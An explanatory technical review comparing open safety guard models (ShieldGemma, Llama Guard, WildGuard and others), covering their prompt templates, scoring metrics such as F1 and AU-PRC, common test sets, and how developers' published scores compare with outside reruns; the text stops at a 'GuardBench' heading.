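# Independent comparisons of ShieldGemma, Llama Guard, WildGuard and other open guard models

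## What guard models do and how they are scored

A guard model is a classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of a chatbot and labels it safe or harmful. Most guard models are language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples. When a guard model flags a message, the chatbot company's software can block the message or replace it with a refusal. ShieldGemma (Google), Llama Guard (Meta) and WildGuard (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle) have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. All three developers published scores in which their own model did well, and outside testers have since ranked the same models in very different orders. Much of the disagreement comes from how guard models assign labels and how testers combine thousands of those labels into one score.

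### Before and after the chatbot

An input guard checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and an output guard checks the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a firm that tests AI models, gives a reason to use each. Blocking a request early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the answer catches harmful replies to innocent-looking requests, though the system may have to hold the reply until the guard has checked it.

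Meta gives a reason for checking answers in its description of Llama Guard 4, on a page hosted by NVIDIA. A chatbot may respond safely to a dangerous question, for instance by declining, and an output guard lets that reply through where an input guard would have blocked the question. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced the rate of safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

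The two positions require different tasks: prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the chatbot's answer, with the message as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) separates the two tasks because users generally ask for information and chatbots generally supply it. In its example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe answer, suggesting that the user steal one from the zoo.

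### How a language model becomes a classifier

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To turn one into a classifier, a developer writes a template that has a slot for the message and ends with a request for a verdict in a set form. The developer then trains the model on many filled-in templates, each labeled with the correct verdict, until the first token it outputs is reliably one of two words.

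Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". The template of Inan and colleagues contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation itself, and the output format. After "unsafe", the model adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can be used as a score between 0 and 1. Whoever uses the score has to choose a cut-off. A prompt that scores 0.7 counts as harmful at a cut-off of 0.5 but passes at 0.8.

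Meta's first training set was small. Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had published and generated answers with an internal Llama model. Meta's in-house red team (people who try to provoke AI models into misbehaving) then labeled the messages and answers. This produced 13,997 prompts with answers, a quarter of which went into the test set. Coverage was very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm.

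In some training examples, the researchers deleted the categories that a message violated from the list and changed the message's label to "safe". This was meant to teach the model to apply only the categories it was given, so that a user could supply a different list without retraining. Older moderation services, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, each enforced one fixed policy.

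### The models

Google released ShieldGemma in 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). All three are versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. The prompt template casts the model as a policy expert, gives it the user's text and, if there is one, the chatbot's response, then states a single safety principle and asks whether the text violates it. The first token of the output is "Yes" or "No". The template also asks for a step-by-step explanation after that, but in its model card Google tells developers to run ShieldGemma in "scoring mode", reading only the probabilities of the two words.

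ShieldGemma checks one rule per run. Its model card provides four rules, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the highest probability across the harms as the overall score, so a message that scores 0.1 on three harms and 0.9 on the fourth scores 0.9 overall. They trained the model on six harms but reported results by type only for the four they targeted; their test data contained only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity. The training set had 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic, a number they chose to match Llama Guard's. According to the card, English is the only supported language, and the model is highly sensitive to how the user words the rule.

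Google has since released ShieldGemma 2, which does not replace the first version. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for ShieldGemma 2, it has 4 billion parameters, builds on Gemma 3 and classifies images. As of January 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* overview page still pointed developers to the 2024 models for text and listed no text successor. Even a recent outside test of ShieldGemma on text therefore evaluates a 2024 model.

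"Llama Guard" refers to four generations of models with different rules. The first (December 2023) is a 7B model built on Llama 2, with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven for Llama Guard 2 (2024, 8B), including privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice (financial, medical or legal). Llama Guard 3 (2024) added defamation and elections, making thirteen, and its 8B version has a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse. It also comes in a 1B version for small devices and an 11B version for images. Llama Guard 4 (2025, 12B) handles text and images together and has the same fourteen categories. The output format is the same in all four generations. Users can rewrite the category list in any of these models, but most testers use the default. A chatbot's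 tip on which shares to buy may therefore violate Llama Guard 2's default rules but not the first version's.

WildGuard is a 7B model built on an open model from the French company Mistral. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained it on 86,759 examples. It reads the user's request and the chatbot's response together and returns three verdicts in one pass: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. If there is no response, that slot is left empty and the last two verdicts read "N/A". Refusals need a separate verdict because a harm verdict can't identify them. For example, when a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless.

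WildGuard's training data covers 13 kinds of risk, from private information to cyberattacks, but the model does not report which kind it has found. Testers can give ShieldGemma or Llama Guard a new policy in the prompt, but WildGuard's template has no list of rules, so the model classifies harm based on what it learned from its training examples.

Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared most of the newer guard models described here, including some of NVIDIA's own. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 (8B) takes a criterion written by the user and returns yes or no. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard uses a built-in template, and Artificial Analysis ran the 8B version with no added instructions. NVIDIA's Nemotron guards include an 8B model that checks text against 23 categories and gives separate ratings for user and chatbot, and a 4B model that can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.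 OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20B and 120B) takes a whole written policy and reasons about it before deciding. When a model reasons first, its first token is no longer the verdict, so a score can't simply be read from that token.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AU-PRC

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. Model A flags 60 prompts, 50 of which are harmful, and Model B flags 150, 85 of which are harmful.

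Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a model flags, which is 0.50 for A (50 of 100) and 0.85 for B (85 of 100). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which is 0.83 for A (50 of 60) and 0.57 for B (85 of 150). So A misses half of the harmful prompts but raises few false alarms, while B misses few harmful prompts but is wrong in more than four of every ten flags.

F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean:

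F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful prompts. For A that is 100 / (60 + 100) = 0.625, and for B it is 170 / (150 + 100) = 0.68. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

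B is the better model on F1, but A is ahead on accuracy, the share of all 1,000 prompts that a model labels correctly, by 94% to 92%. A model that never flags anything would score 90% on accuracy, which is why F1 is usually preferred when harmful text is rare. But F1 ignores the harmless prompts that a model correctly allows, and it does not show which kind of error a model makes. B blocks 65 harmless prompts, compared with 10 for A. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports specificity, the share of safe content that a model allows, which is 98.9% for A and 92.8% for B.

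A and B could be the same model at two cut-offs. At a strict cut-off it flags 60 prompts; at a looser one it flags those 60 and another 90, of which 35 are harmful. The F1 changes even though the model is the same. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AU-PRC, avoids this problem by covering every cut-off. The tester sorts all 1,000 prompts by score, lowers the cut-off one prompt at a time, calculates precision and recall at each step, and plots one against the other. The points for A and B both lie on the resulting curve. If every harmful prompt has a higher score than every harmless one, the area under the curve is 1. If the scores are random, it is about 0.10 here, the share of prompts that are harmful. AU-PRC therefore measures how well a model ranks prompts, but it doesn't measure whether a particular cut-off is well chosen.

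Some developers instead report optimal F1, the highest F1 at any cut-off. Finding it requires using the test set's correct labels to choose the cut-off, which a company running a live chatbot cannot do.

A model can score much higher on ranking harmful prompts than on flagging them. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Zeng and colleagues report an AU-PRC of 0.588 for OpenAI's Moderation API but an F1 of only 0.254. This cannot be the optimal F1, as the column heading labels it, because a precision-recall curve whose F1 never exceeds 0.254 has an area of at most about 0.32 under it. Zeng and colleagues took rival models' scores on outside test sets from earlier papers, and this F1 presumably reflects a fixed cut-off. They give only F1 for WildGuard because, they say, it returns only a yes or a no. In principle, a tester could also rank prompts by the probability WildGuard assigns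 to "yes".

### The test sets

The same few labelled text datasets appear in nearly every comparison. Most of the counts below come from Rao and colleagues, but the figures for XSTest and the larger version of ToxicChat come from Artificial Analysis.

| Test set | Source of the text | Size | Share harmful | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Web pages (Common Crawl) | 1,680 texts | 31% | Labels follow OpenAI's eight categories |
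| ToxicChat | Real prompts to a public chatbot demo | 2,853 or 5,083 prompts | 13% or 7% | Human annotators, majority vote |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic prompts with chatbot answers | About 1,700 pairs | Prompts about 45%, responses about 17% | Three annotators per item, majority vote |
| XSTest | Hand-written prompts | 450 prompts | 44% | Its authors wrote each prompt as safe or unsafe |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, and answers to direct and jailbreak prompts | 239 prompts, 602 responses | Prompts 100%, responses 45% | Prompts harmful by design |
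| BeaverTails | Provocative prompts with answers from a 7B model | 3,021 responses, sampled from 33,400 | 57% | Human annotators |
| Aegis | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data | 359 prompts | 65% | Human annotators |

The share of harmful items varies widely between test sets, and it changes what a score means. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so every flag is correct and precision is always 1. F1 therefore depends only on recall, and a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 67.2% for the first Llama Guard on HarmBench prompts, which corresponds to a recall of about 51%.

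Published ToxicChat scores cannot be compared without knowing which version of the test set each tester used. Rao and colleagues used the 2,853 test prompts that humans had annotated, 362 of them harmful. Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts and puts the toxic share at roughly 7%, which would also be about 360. The two versions therefore appear to contain the same harmful prompts and differ only in the number of harmless ones. A model with Model B's recall and false-alarm rate would have an F1 of about 0.72 on the smaller version and about 0.61 on the larger one, provided that the extra harmless prompts cause false alarms at the same rate as the others.

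OpenAI's set poses a different problem because it consists of passages from the web, not prompts or chatbot answers. Zeng and colleagues noticed this and fed the passages to ShieldGemma as chatbot output with an empty user message. Rao and colleagues counted the same passages as prompts. Both choices are defensible, but a guard model with separate instructions for users and chatbots may well classify the same passage differently depending on whether it is labelled as a user's or a chatbot's.

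The labels used to score guard models are also imperfect. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators using Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. The researchers settled disputes by majority vote, dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, and re-read by hand the ones where GPT-4 disagreed with the humans. With kappas of this size, a fair number of labels must still be open to reasonable dispute, so small gaps between models on this set deserve little weight. The WildGuard paper also contains a clerical error about a companion set of chatbot answers to XSTest prompts. Its text counts 368 harmful responses and 78 benign ones, while its table of statistics reverses the numbers.

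Annotators also labeled each set according to its own definition of harm. Aegis has a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous cases, BeaverTails counts controversial political topics, and much of XSTest consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Inan and colleagues considered this lack of a common standard the main obstacle to comparing guard models. Meta gives the same reason for not publishing a comparison of Llama Guard 4 with competitors' models, which follow different policies.

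## The view that the developers' scores are sound

All three developers tested their guard models on public datasets and on their own examples. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests, and several laboratories have done so. Their reruns confirm more of the published scores than the conflicting rankings suggest. They give less support to the comparisons the developers drew from those scores, especially Google's.

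### Where ShieldGemma's headline figures come from

The abstract of *ShieldGemma* reports that the models outperform Llama Guard by 10.8% in AU-PRC on public benchmarks, and WildGuard by 4.3%. Zeng and colleagues took this as evidence that a guard model trained mainly on synthetic text can generalise to data from other sources. Both figures can be calculated from one table in their paper. Its results on the two public datasets are below, with scores out of 100, so a difference of 0.01 in the original is one point here.

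| Model | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, AU-PRC | ToxicChat, F1 | ToxicChat, AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.2 | 88.7 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 | 90.7 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 75.8 | 84.7 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.1 | – | 47.1 | – |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | – | 70.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.5 | – | 68.3 | – |

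The 10.8 is the 9B model's average lead over the first Llama Guard in AU-PRC:

ShieldGemma 9B: (90.7 + 78.2) / 2 = 84.45

Llama Guard: (84.7 + 62.6) / 2 = 73.65

Difference: 10.8 points

The lead is 15.6 points on ToxicChat and 6.0 on OpenAI's set. Zeng and colleagues stress that the two models are similar in size and amount of training data, so neither factor explains the gap.

The 4.3-point difference in the abstract is in F1, although most readers would take it for AU-PRC, the only measure mentioned there. The table has no AU-PRC for WildGuard. ShieldGemma 9B's F1 averages 75.75 over the two datasets, and WildGuard's averages 71.45. That lead comes entirely from OpenAI's dataset, where ShieldGemma 9B is 10 points ahead. On ToxicChat, WildGuard leads ShieldGemma 9B by 70.8 to 69.4 and also narrowly beats the 2B model. In the body of the paper, Zeng and colleagues write that all the ShieldGemma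 models outperform all the baselines, which is true of the averages but not of each dataset.

Google could have reported larger leads in its headline by using its 27B model, which beat Llama Guard by 11.2 points and WildGuard by just over 5.

The F1 comparison was unequal, however, because ShieldGemma's score was its optimal F1, the highest it reaches at any cut-off, while WildGuard's was what a user gets without adjusting anything. Google could reply that it tells customers to adjust the cut-off to their own use, and that optimal F1 shows how well ShieldGemma can perform with a well-chosen cut-off. That is a fair description of the model's potential, but it doesn't make the score comparable with WildGuard's unadjusted one.

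In the table's caption, Zeng and colleagues credit the rivals' copied scores on the two public datasets to Inan and colleagues and to *AEGIS* (2024), a paper by NVIDIA researchers about their own guard models. The caption does not mention the WildGuard paper, although all the rivals' F1 scores in the table exactly match those that Rao and colleagues had published there. Copying scores is normal practice and these copies are accurate, but it means that nobody at Google checked whether the rivals had run under the same conditions as ShieldGemma.

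ShieldGemma and WildGuard did not receive the same information in at least one test. For OpenAI's dataset, the only one on which ShieldGemma led in F1, Zeng and colleagues put OpenAI's own category definitions into ShieldGemma's prompt, tested each passage against each definition, and combined the results. WildGuard's template does not accept such definitions.

The AU-PRC comparison with Llama Guard is fairer. It involves no cut-off, and Inan and colleagues had likewise given Llama Guard the definitions that went with each test set. In *AEGIS*, NVIDIA researchers report that they reran Llama Guard on both datasets, reproducing its AU-PRC on OpenAI's set and getting a slightly higher one on ToxicChat than Inan and colleagues had. Google used the lower, original figure, so 10.8 points may slightly overstate ShieldGemma's lead.

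Google's remaining evidence comes from its own test set of 4,500 examples, half of them prompts and half responses. Its researchers had a language model write about 120,000 examples and added 14,000 from Anthropic's public data. An earlier Gemma model scored each example, and the researchers kept 15,000, mainly those that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Three people labelled each one, and the 4,500 not used for training became the test set. On this set, ShieldGemma 9B has an F1 of 82.8 for prompts and 75.3 for responses, compared with 81.0 and 71.3 for GPT-4 and 77.9 and 65.6 for WildGuard.

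These examples are harder than average by design, which is a strength of the test. But ShieldGemma was trained on examples from the same pool, labelled by the same process. In their breakdown of the results by type of harm, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, and it must also disadvantage WildGuard.

### How the claim travelled

Later papers repeated Google's claim without rerunning the comparison. *OneShield* (2025), which presents another guardrail system, credits ShieldGemma with a 10.8% improvement over both Llama Guard and WildGuard. It omits the name of the measure, and the figure never applied to WildGuard.

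*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) quotes both figures correctly in an appendix, where it describes ShieldGemma's performance on public benchmarks. But in the paper's own tests on six public datasets, WildGuard had a higher F1 than ShieldGemma 9B on five. ShieldGemma led on the sixth, OpenAI's set, by 79.6 to 64.9.

Some papers copied Google's numbers into their tables of results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's guard models, gives ShieldGemma 9B an F1 of 82.1 on OpenAI's set and 69.4 on ToxicChat, and the 27B model 80.5 and 72.9. All four match Google's optimal F1 scores exactly, which is very unlikely to happen in a new run, particularly one with a fixed cut-off. The table labels the measure only as F1, although the other models' scores don't have the advantage of an optimal cut-off. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) has the same four numbers and the rest of ShieldGemma's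 row. Only Google measured the 82.1 that appears in all three papers, though a reader might take it for three separate results.

WildGuard's scores have spread in the same way. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *GuardReasoner* that they replicated their baselines with the original code. But their six prompt scores for WildGuard are the ones Rao and colleagues published to one decimal place, with a zero added as the second decimal. *GuardReasoner*'s scores for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, which the WildGuard paper did not cover, appear to be new measurements.

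### WildGuard's own results

Rao and colleagues make a broader claim than Google does. They present WildGuard as the best open model for judging prompts and refusals, at least equal to the best for judging responses, and roughly level with GPT-4 overall. They tested it on ten public benchmarks and their own WildGuardTest, reporting F1 throughout. For GPT-4, they tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best, which gave their main competitor a fair chance. The averages below, for harmful prompts and responses, include MD-Judge, an open classifier that judges only responses.

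| Model | Prompts, five public sets | Responses, four public sets | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Responses, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.1 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 87.9 | 77.3 |
| MD-Judge | – | 80.9 | – | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 74.4 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 50.5 |

This table shows that WildGuard is level with GPT-4, as the paper claims, and well ahead of both versions of Llama Guard. The percentages in the paper's abstract need more care because some are relative differences and others are absolute. The "26.4% improvement on refusal detection" is relative. WildGuard's F1 for refusals is 88.6, which is 18.5 points higher than the 70.1 of the only other open model built for the task. The 3.9% lead over GPT-4 on disguised prompts is an absolute difference between F1 scores.

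WildGuardTest favours WildGuard for the same reason that Google's test set favours ShieldGemma. The same process produced its items and the synthetic part of WildGuard's training data, and both cover the same 13 kinds of risk. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that models built on other definitions of harm might score lower on it for that reason alone. Some of the public test sets are also related to WildGuard's training data, which includes the public prompts from which NVIDIA built the training half of its Aegis dataset. WildGuard's F1 on the Aegis test set is 89.4.

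Rao and colleagues showed how much the choice of training data matters by removing one source at a time and retraining WildGuard. Real conversations with chatbots supplied only 1,888 training examples, about 2% of the total. Without them, the model's F1 on ToxicChat, which also consists of real prompts, fell by 10.3 points.

WildGuard's two lowest scores among the five public prompt sets are 70.8 on ToxicChat and 72.1 on OpenAI's set. One of NVIDIA's Aegis models beat it on ToxicChat, with 73.0, and both versions of Llama Guard beat it on OpenAI's set. Google calculated its 4.3-point lead on these same two datasets. It had an innocent reason to choose them, since Inan and colleagues had used both for Llama Guard and their results were available for comparison. But WildGuard scored between 89.4 and 99.5 on the other three sets, so a comparison over all five would have looked very different.

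There is also good evidence that Rao and colleagues did not flatter WildGuard by running other models badly. IBM's researchers later ran the first two versions of Llama Guard themselves for *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on IBM's own guard models. Their F1 scores for Llama Guard 2 were 47.2 on ToxicChat, 75.8 on OpenAI's set and 71.8 on Aegis, compared with the 47.1, 76.1 and 71.8 that Rao and colleagues had reported. For the first Llama Guard, the two teams' scores were within about two points of each other on all three. IBM had no interest in confirming a rival's results, so this agreement strongly supports WildGuard's lead over those versions.

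### Llama Guard's own results

Meta's original claims for Llama Guard were more modest than the other two developers' claims for their models. Inan and colleagues mainly compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's Moderation API, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AU-PRC). On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 94.5 for prompts and 95.3 for responses, while the API scored 76.4 and 76.9. On OpenAI's test set, the API scored 85.6 and Llama Guard 84.7. On ToxicChat, which neither developer had used for training, Llama Guard scored 62.6 and the API 58.8.

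Inan and colleagues take the scores above 94 to show how high a guard model can score when the test follows the policy it was trained on, not to predict its performance elsewhere. They stress that Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data without training on any examples from it. For this test, they replaced Llama Guard's usual categories with those of the test set. The published figures for the two outside datasets therefore describe Llama Guard with a tailored prompt, and users who keep the default categories may get different results.

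Later versions still score higher on their developers' own tests than on outside ones. For Llama Guard 3, Zheng and colleagues cite an F1 of 93.9 and an AU-PRC of 98.5 on Meta's internal English tests. Nobody outside Meta can check these scores. On ToxicChat, every outside laboratory discussed below reports an F1 between 47 and 55 for the model.

### An outside rerun of ShieldGemma and WildGuard

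*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest check on the published figures. Lek and colleagues ran WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, all three sizes of ShieldGemma and several other models on the same public datasets, and reported AU-PRC for each. They have a stake in the results because the paper introduces their own guard model, which ranks first on average F1, less than a tenth of a point ahead of WildGuard. But they have no obvious reason to favour ShieldGemma over WildGuard or the reverse.

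Lek and colleagues reproduced WildGuard's published scores almost exactly. They measured an F1 of 72.6 on OpenAI's set and 70.6 on ToxicChat, where Rao and colleagues had published 72.1 and 70.8. On two sets of responses, BeaverTails and the answers to XSTest prompts, Lek's group measured 84.1 and 94.7, and the published scores were 84.4 and 94.7.

For ShieldGemma the outcome depends on the size of the model. The table compares AU-PRC.

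| Model | OpenAI Moderation, Google | OpenAI Moderation, rerun | ToxicChat, Google | ToxicChat, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 88.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.7 | 88.7 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 88.6 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 63.7 |

In the rerun, the 9B model scored two points lower on one dataset and nearly two points higher on the other than in Google's table, so its average barely changed, from 84.5 to 84.4. Google's claim about Llama Guard also holds, at least against the newer versions that Lek and colleagues tested. Llama Guard 3 averages 72.6 over the same two datasets and Llama Guard 4 averages 67.7, so ShieldGemma 9B leads them by 11.7 and 16.6 points. Almost all of its lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from ToxicChat.

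The claim about WildGuard is less well supported. Lek and colleagues calculated an AU-PRC for WildGuard, which allows the comparison that Google's abstract seems to describe. WildGuard averages 84.5 over the two datasets and ShieldGemma 9B averages 84.4, so ShieldGemma has no lead on this measure. ShieldGemma 9B still leads by about two points in F1, with both models at an ordinary fixed cut-off.

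Both of Google's comparisons also depend on the choice of datasets. Lek and colleagues tested on four more: the XSTest prompts, the answers to them, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, another collection of chatbot answers. On all four, ShieldGemma 9B ranked items less well than both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, trailing WildGuard by 6 to 10 points of AU-PRC. Over all six datasets, WildGuard averages 92.7, ShieldGemma 9B 87.7 and Llama Guard 3 87.3.

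WildGuard has some advantage on these extra sets, because Rao and colleagues modelled part of its training data on XSTest's categories and collected the XSTest answers themselves. Llama Guard 3 has no such connection but still scores higher than ShieldGemma 9B on all four. Google's figures for the 9B model are accurate, but they cover the two datasets where it does best relative to these rivals.

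### Whether laboratories agree with each other

A laboratory can also make mistakes when it reruns a test, so it is useful to compare different laboratories' results for the same model. Llama Guard 3 suits this comparison because most testers run it with Meta's default list of categories. Four teams have published its F1 scores on three common datasets, and all four also tested ShieldGemma 9B.

| Model and test set | *Granite Guardian* | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
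|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 54.2 | 53.1 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, OpenAI Moderation | 23.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, ToxicChat | 18.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, BeaverTails | 45.9 | 63.6 | 50.9 | 68.8 |

The scores for Llama Guard 3 agree closely. On BeaverTails the four scores lie within about a tenth of a point of one another, and on OpenAI's set within 0.6. The one outlier, 47.5 on ToxicChat, is low because Zheng and colleagues used the longer version of the test set, whose extra harmless prompts lower F1. Their ToxicChat scores for ShieldGemma 9B and WildGuard are also six to eight points below those of Lek and colleagues.

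This supports the view that published scores are sound. Teams in different countries get the same result when a model comes with a default prompt and the test set is the same. The agreement also makes it unlikely that Lek and colleagues ran their tests carelessly.

Scores don't always agree, though, even for a model with a default prompt. On SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3's F1 is 44.4 according to Liu and colleagues, 70.5 according to IBM, 88.6 according to Lek and colleagues and 89.0 according to Zheng and colleagues. WildGuard's is 64.2 according to Rao and colleagues and 92.4 in the rerun by Lek and colleagues. The full dataset is very large, and each team drew its own sample. Lek and colleagues describe nearly the same sampling rule as IBM, which was to keep only prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe answer, but the two results for Llama Guard 3 still differ by 18 points. The two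 teams may have started from different releases of the data or used different labels. Whatever the cause, SafeRLHF scores from different papers can't be compared.

One of WildGuard's results also remains unexplained. Zheng and colleagues measured an F1 of 64.9 for it on OpenAI's set, about seven points below the published score, although they used the same 1,680 texts. On BeaverTails, they measured 84.1 for WildGuard, the same score that Lek and colleagues found.

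ShieldGemma 9B's scores vary far more than Llama Guard 3's. Its F1 on BeaverTails runs from 45.9 to 68.8 across the four teams, though three of them list the same 3,021 responses. This is probably because ShieldGemma has no single default prompt, so the tester must choose which rules to insert, whether to run the model once or several times per message, and how to combine the results. IBM's researchers used only the rule on dangerous content in all their tests, to compare ShieldGemma directly with their own model's single definition of harm. OpenAI's set also contains sexual text, hate speech and harassment, which that rule does not cover, and ShieldGemma's F1 there fell to 23.4.

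### Why the 2B and 27B models fell short

The choice of cut-off cannot explain the poor AU-PRC of ShieldGemma 2B and 27B in the rerun. An error in turning the model's output into a score is also unlikely. Google's formula contains two adjustable settings, a temperature and a smoothing term, but for the published results Zeng and colleagues set the first to 1 and the second to 0. The formula then reduces to

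score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. A different temperature would stretch or squeeze the scores but leave their order unchanged.

The wording of the rules is a more plausible cause. Google tested ToxicChat prompts against all six of its harm types, but for OpenAI's set it used OpenAI's definitions and presented each passage as a chatbot's answer. According to their appendix, Lek and colleagues downloaded the released models from Hugging Face and used each one's official template and recommended settings. They don't specify which of ShieldGemma's rules they inserted, whether they combined several, or whether they treated OpenAI's passages as prompts or as answers. The official templates for Llama Guard and WildGuard settle most of these choices, but ShieldGemma's leaves open the most important one, which rules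 to insert.

But the rules do not fully explain the pattern. If Lek and colleagues used the same rules for all three sizes, it is odd that the 9B model matched Google's figures while the 2B and 27B models fell 17 points or more below them. It is odder still that the largest model, the 27B, has the lowest average AU-PRC across all six datasets, at 71.8, compared with 77.3 for the 2B model and 87.7 for the 9B.

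Other teams did not find the 27B model so weak. IBM's researchers reported a related measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On ToxicChat it was 81.1% for the 2B model, 85.1% for the 9B and 88.0% for the 27B, and on OpenAI's set it was 70.9%, 72.1% and 72.4%. IBM's use of a single rule lowered all three models' results on OpenAI's set, but the larger models still ranked items slightly better, as one would expect. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 27B model's F1 is also within about three points of the 9B model's on the five prompt sets for which Google had published no scores. Lek and colleagues' rerun therefore probably contains a fault specific to the 27B model, in the prompt or in how they loaded the model, and it is weak evidence against Google's figures for that size.

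The evidence for Google's scores is weaker for the 2B model. Liu and colleagues also found that it did badly while the 9B model did well. Their F1 scores on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, imply that the 9B model flagged 85 and the 2B model only 3. The F1 scores don't show whether the 2B model ranked the prompts badly or gave nearly all of them scores below the cut-off. IBM's figures favour the second explanation, since the 2B model's ranking in IBM's tests was only slightly worse than the 9B model's. But no outside team in this group has come close to Google's AU-PRC for the 2B model, so a company that wants to use it for its speed would need to test it with its own rules first.

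## The view that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard miss too much harmful text

A guard model can let too much harmful text through even if its published scores are accurate. Several outside tests have found low recall for ShieldGemma and for some versions of Llama Guard, while WildGuard usually does better in the same tests. Some testers conclude that companies should not rely on the first two.

### Why a miss may cost more than a false alarm

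If a guard model misses a request for help with an attack, the chatbot may answer it, the company may never find out, and the harm may be irreversible. Blocking a harmless question only annoys the user, who can rephrase it or complain, and the company learns of the mistake.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), who work at the AI company Domyn, rank guard models by recall in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. In their view, high precision cannot make up for low recall, so a guard that catches a quarter of harmful text is inadequate however reliable its flags are. Artificial Analysis puts recall first for clinical tools, child safety and regulated systems, where a single miss can be unacceptable, but puts specificity first for social platforms and creative tools.

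High recall isn't enough, because a program that flags every message has a recall of 100% and is useless. Anyone who puts recall first has to say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more harmful message, which Harsh and colleagues do not do.

Test sets that contain only harmful prompts measure misses most directly. Recall there follows from F1 alone:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

SimpleSafetyTests, the set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, is one of these. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives ShieldGemma 9B an F1 of 83.7, which means the model flagged 72 of the 100. Liu and colleagues' result implies 85, and a third laboratory's implies about 92. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 each flagged 99, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 96. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* imply a recall of 43% for ShieldGemma 9B, 98% for Llama Guard 3 and 95% for Llama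 Guard 4. On requests this blunt, ShieldGemma does miss too much, but the recent versions of Llama Guard do not.

Some of the HarmBench requests that ShieldGemma misses may fall outside its rules. A quarter of the 400 requests in the full HarmBench list concern copyright, and Google supplies no rule for it. Harsh and colleagues removed those requests, along with others on cybercrime, illegal activity and misinformation. Even the smallest ShieldGemma model flagged 82% of the 103 that remained.

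### GuardBench

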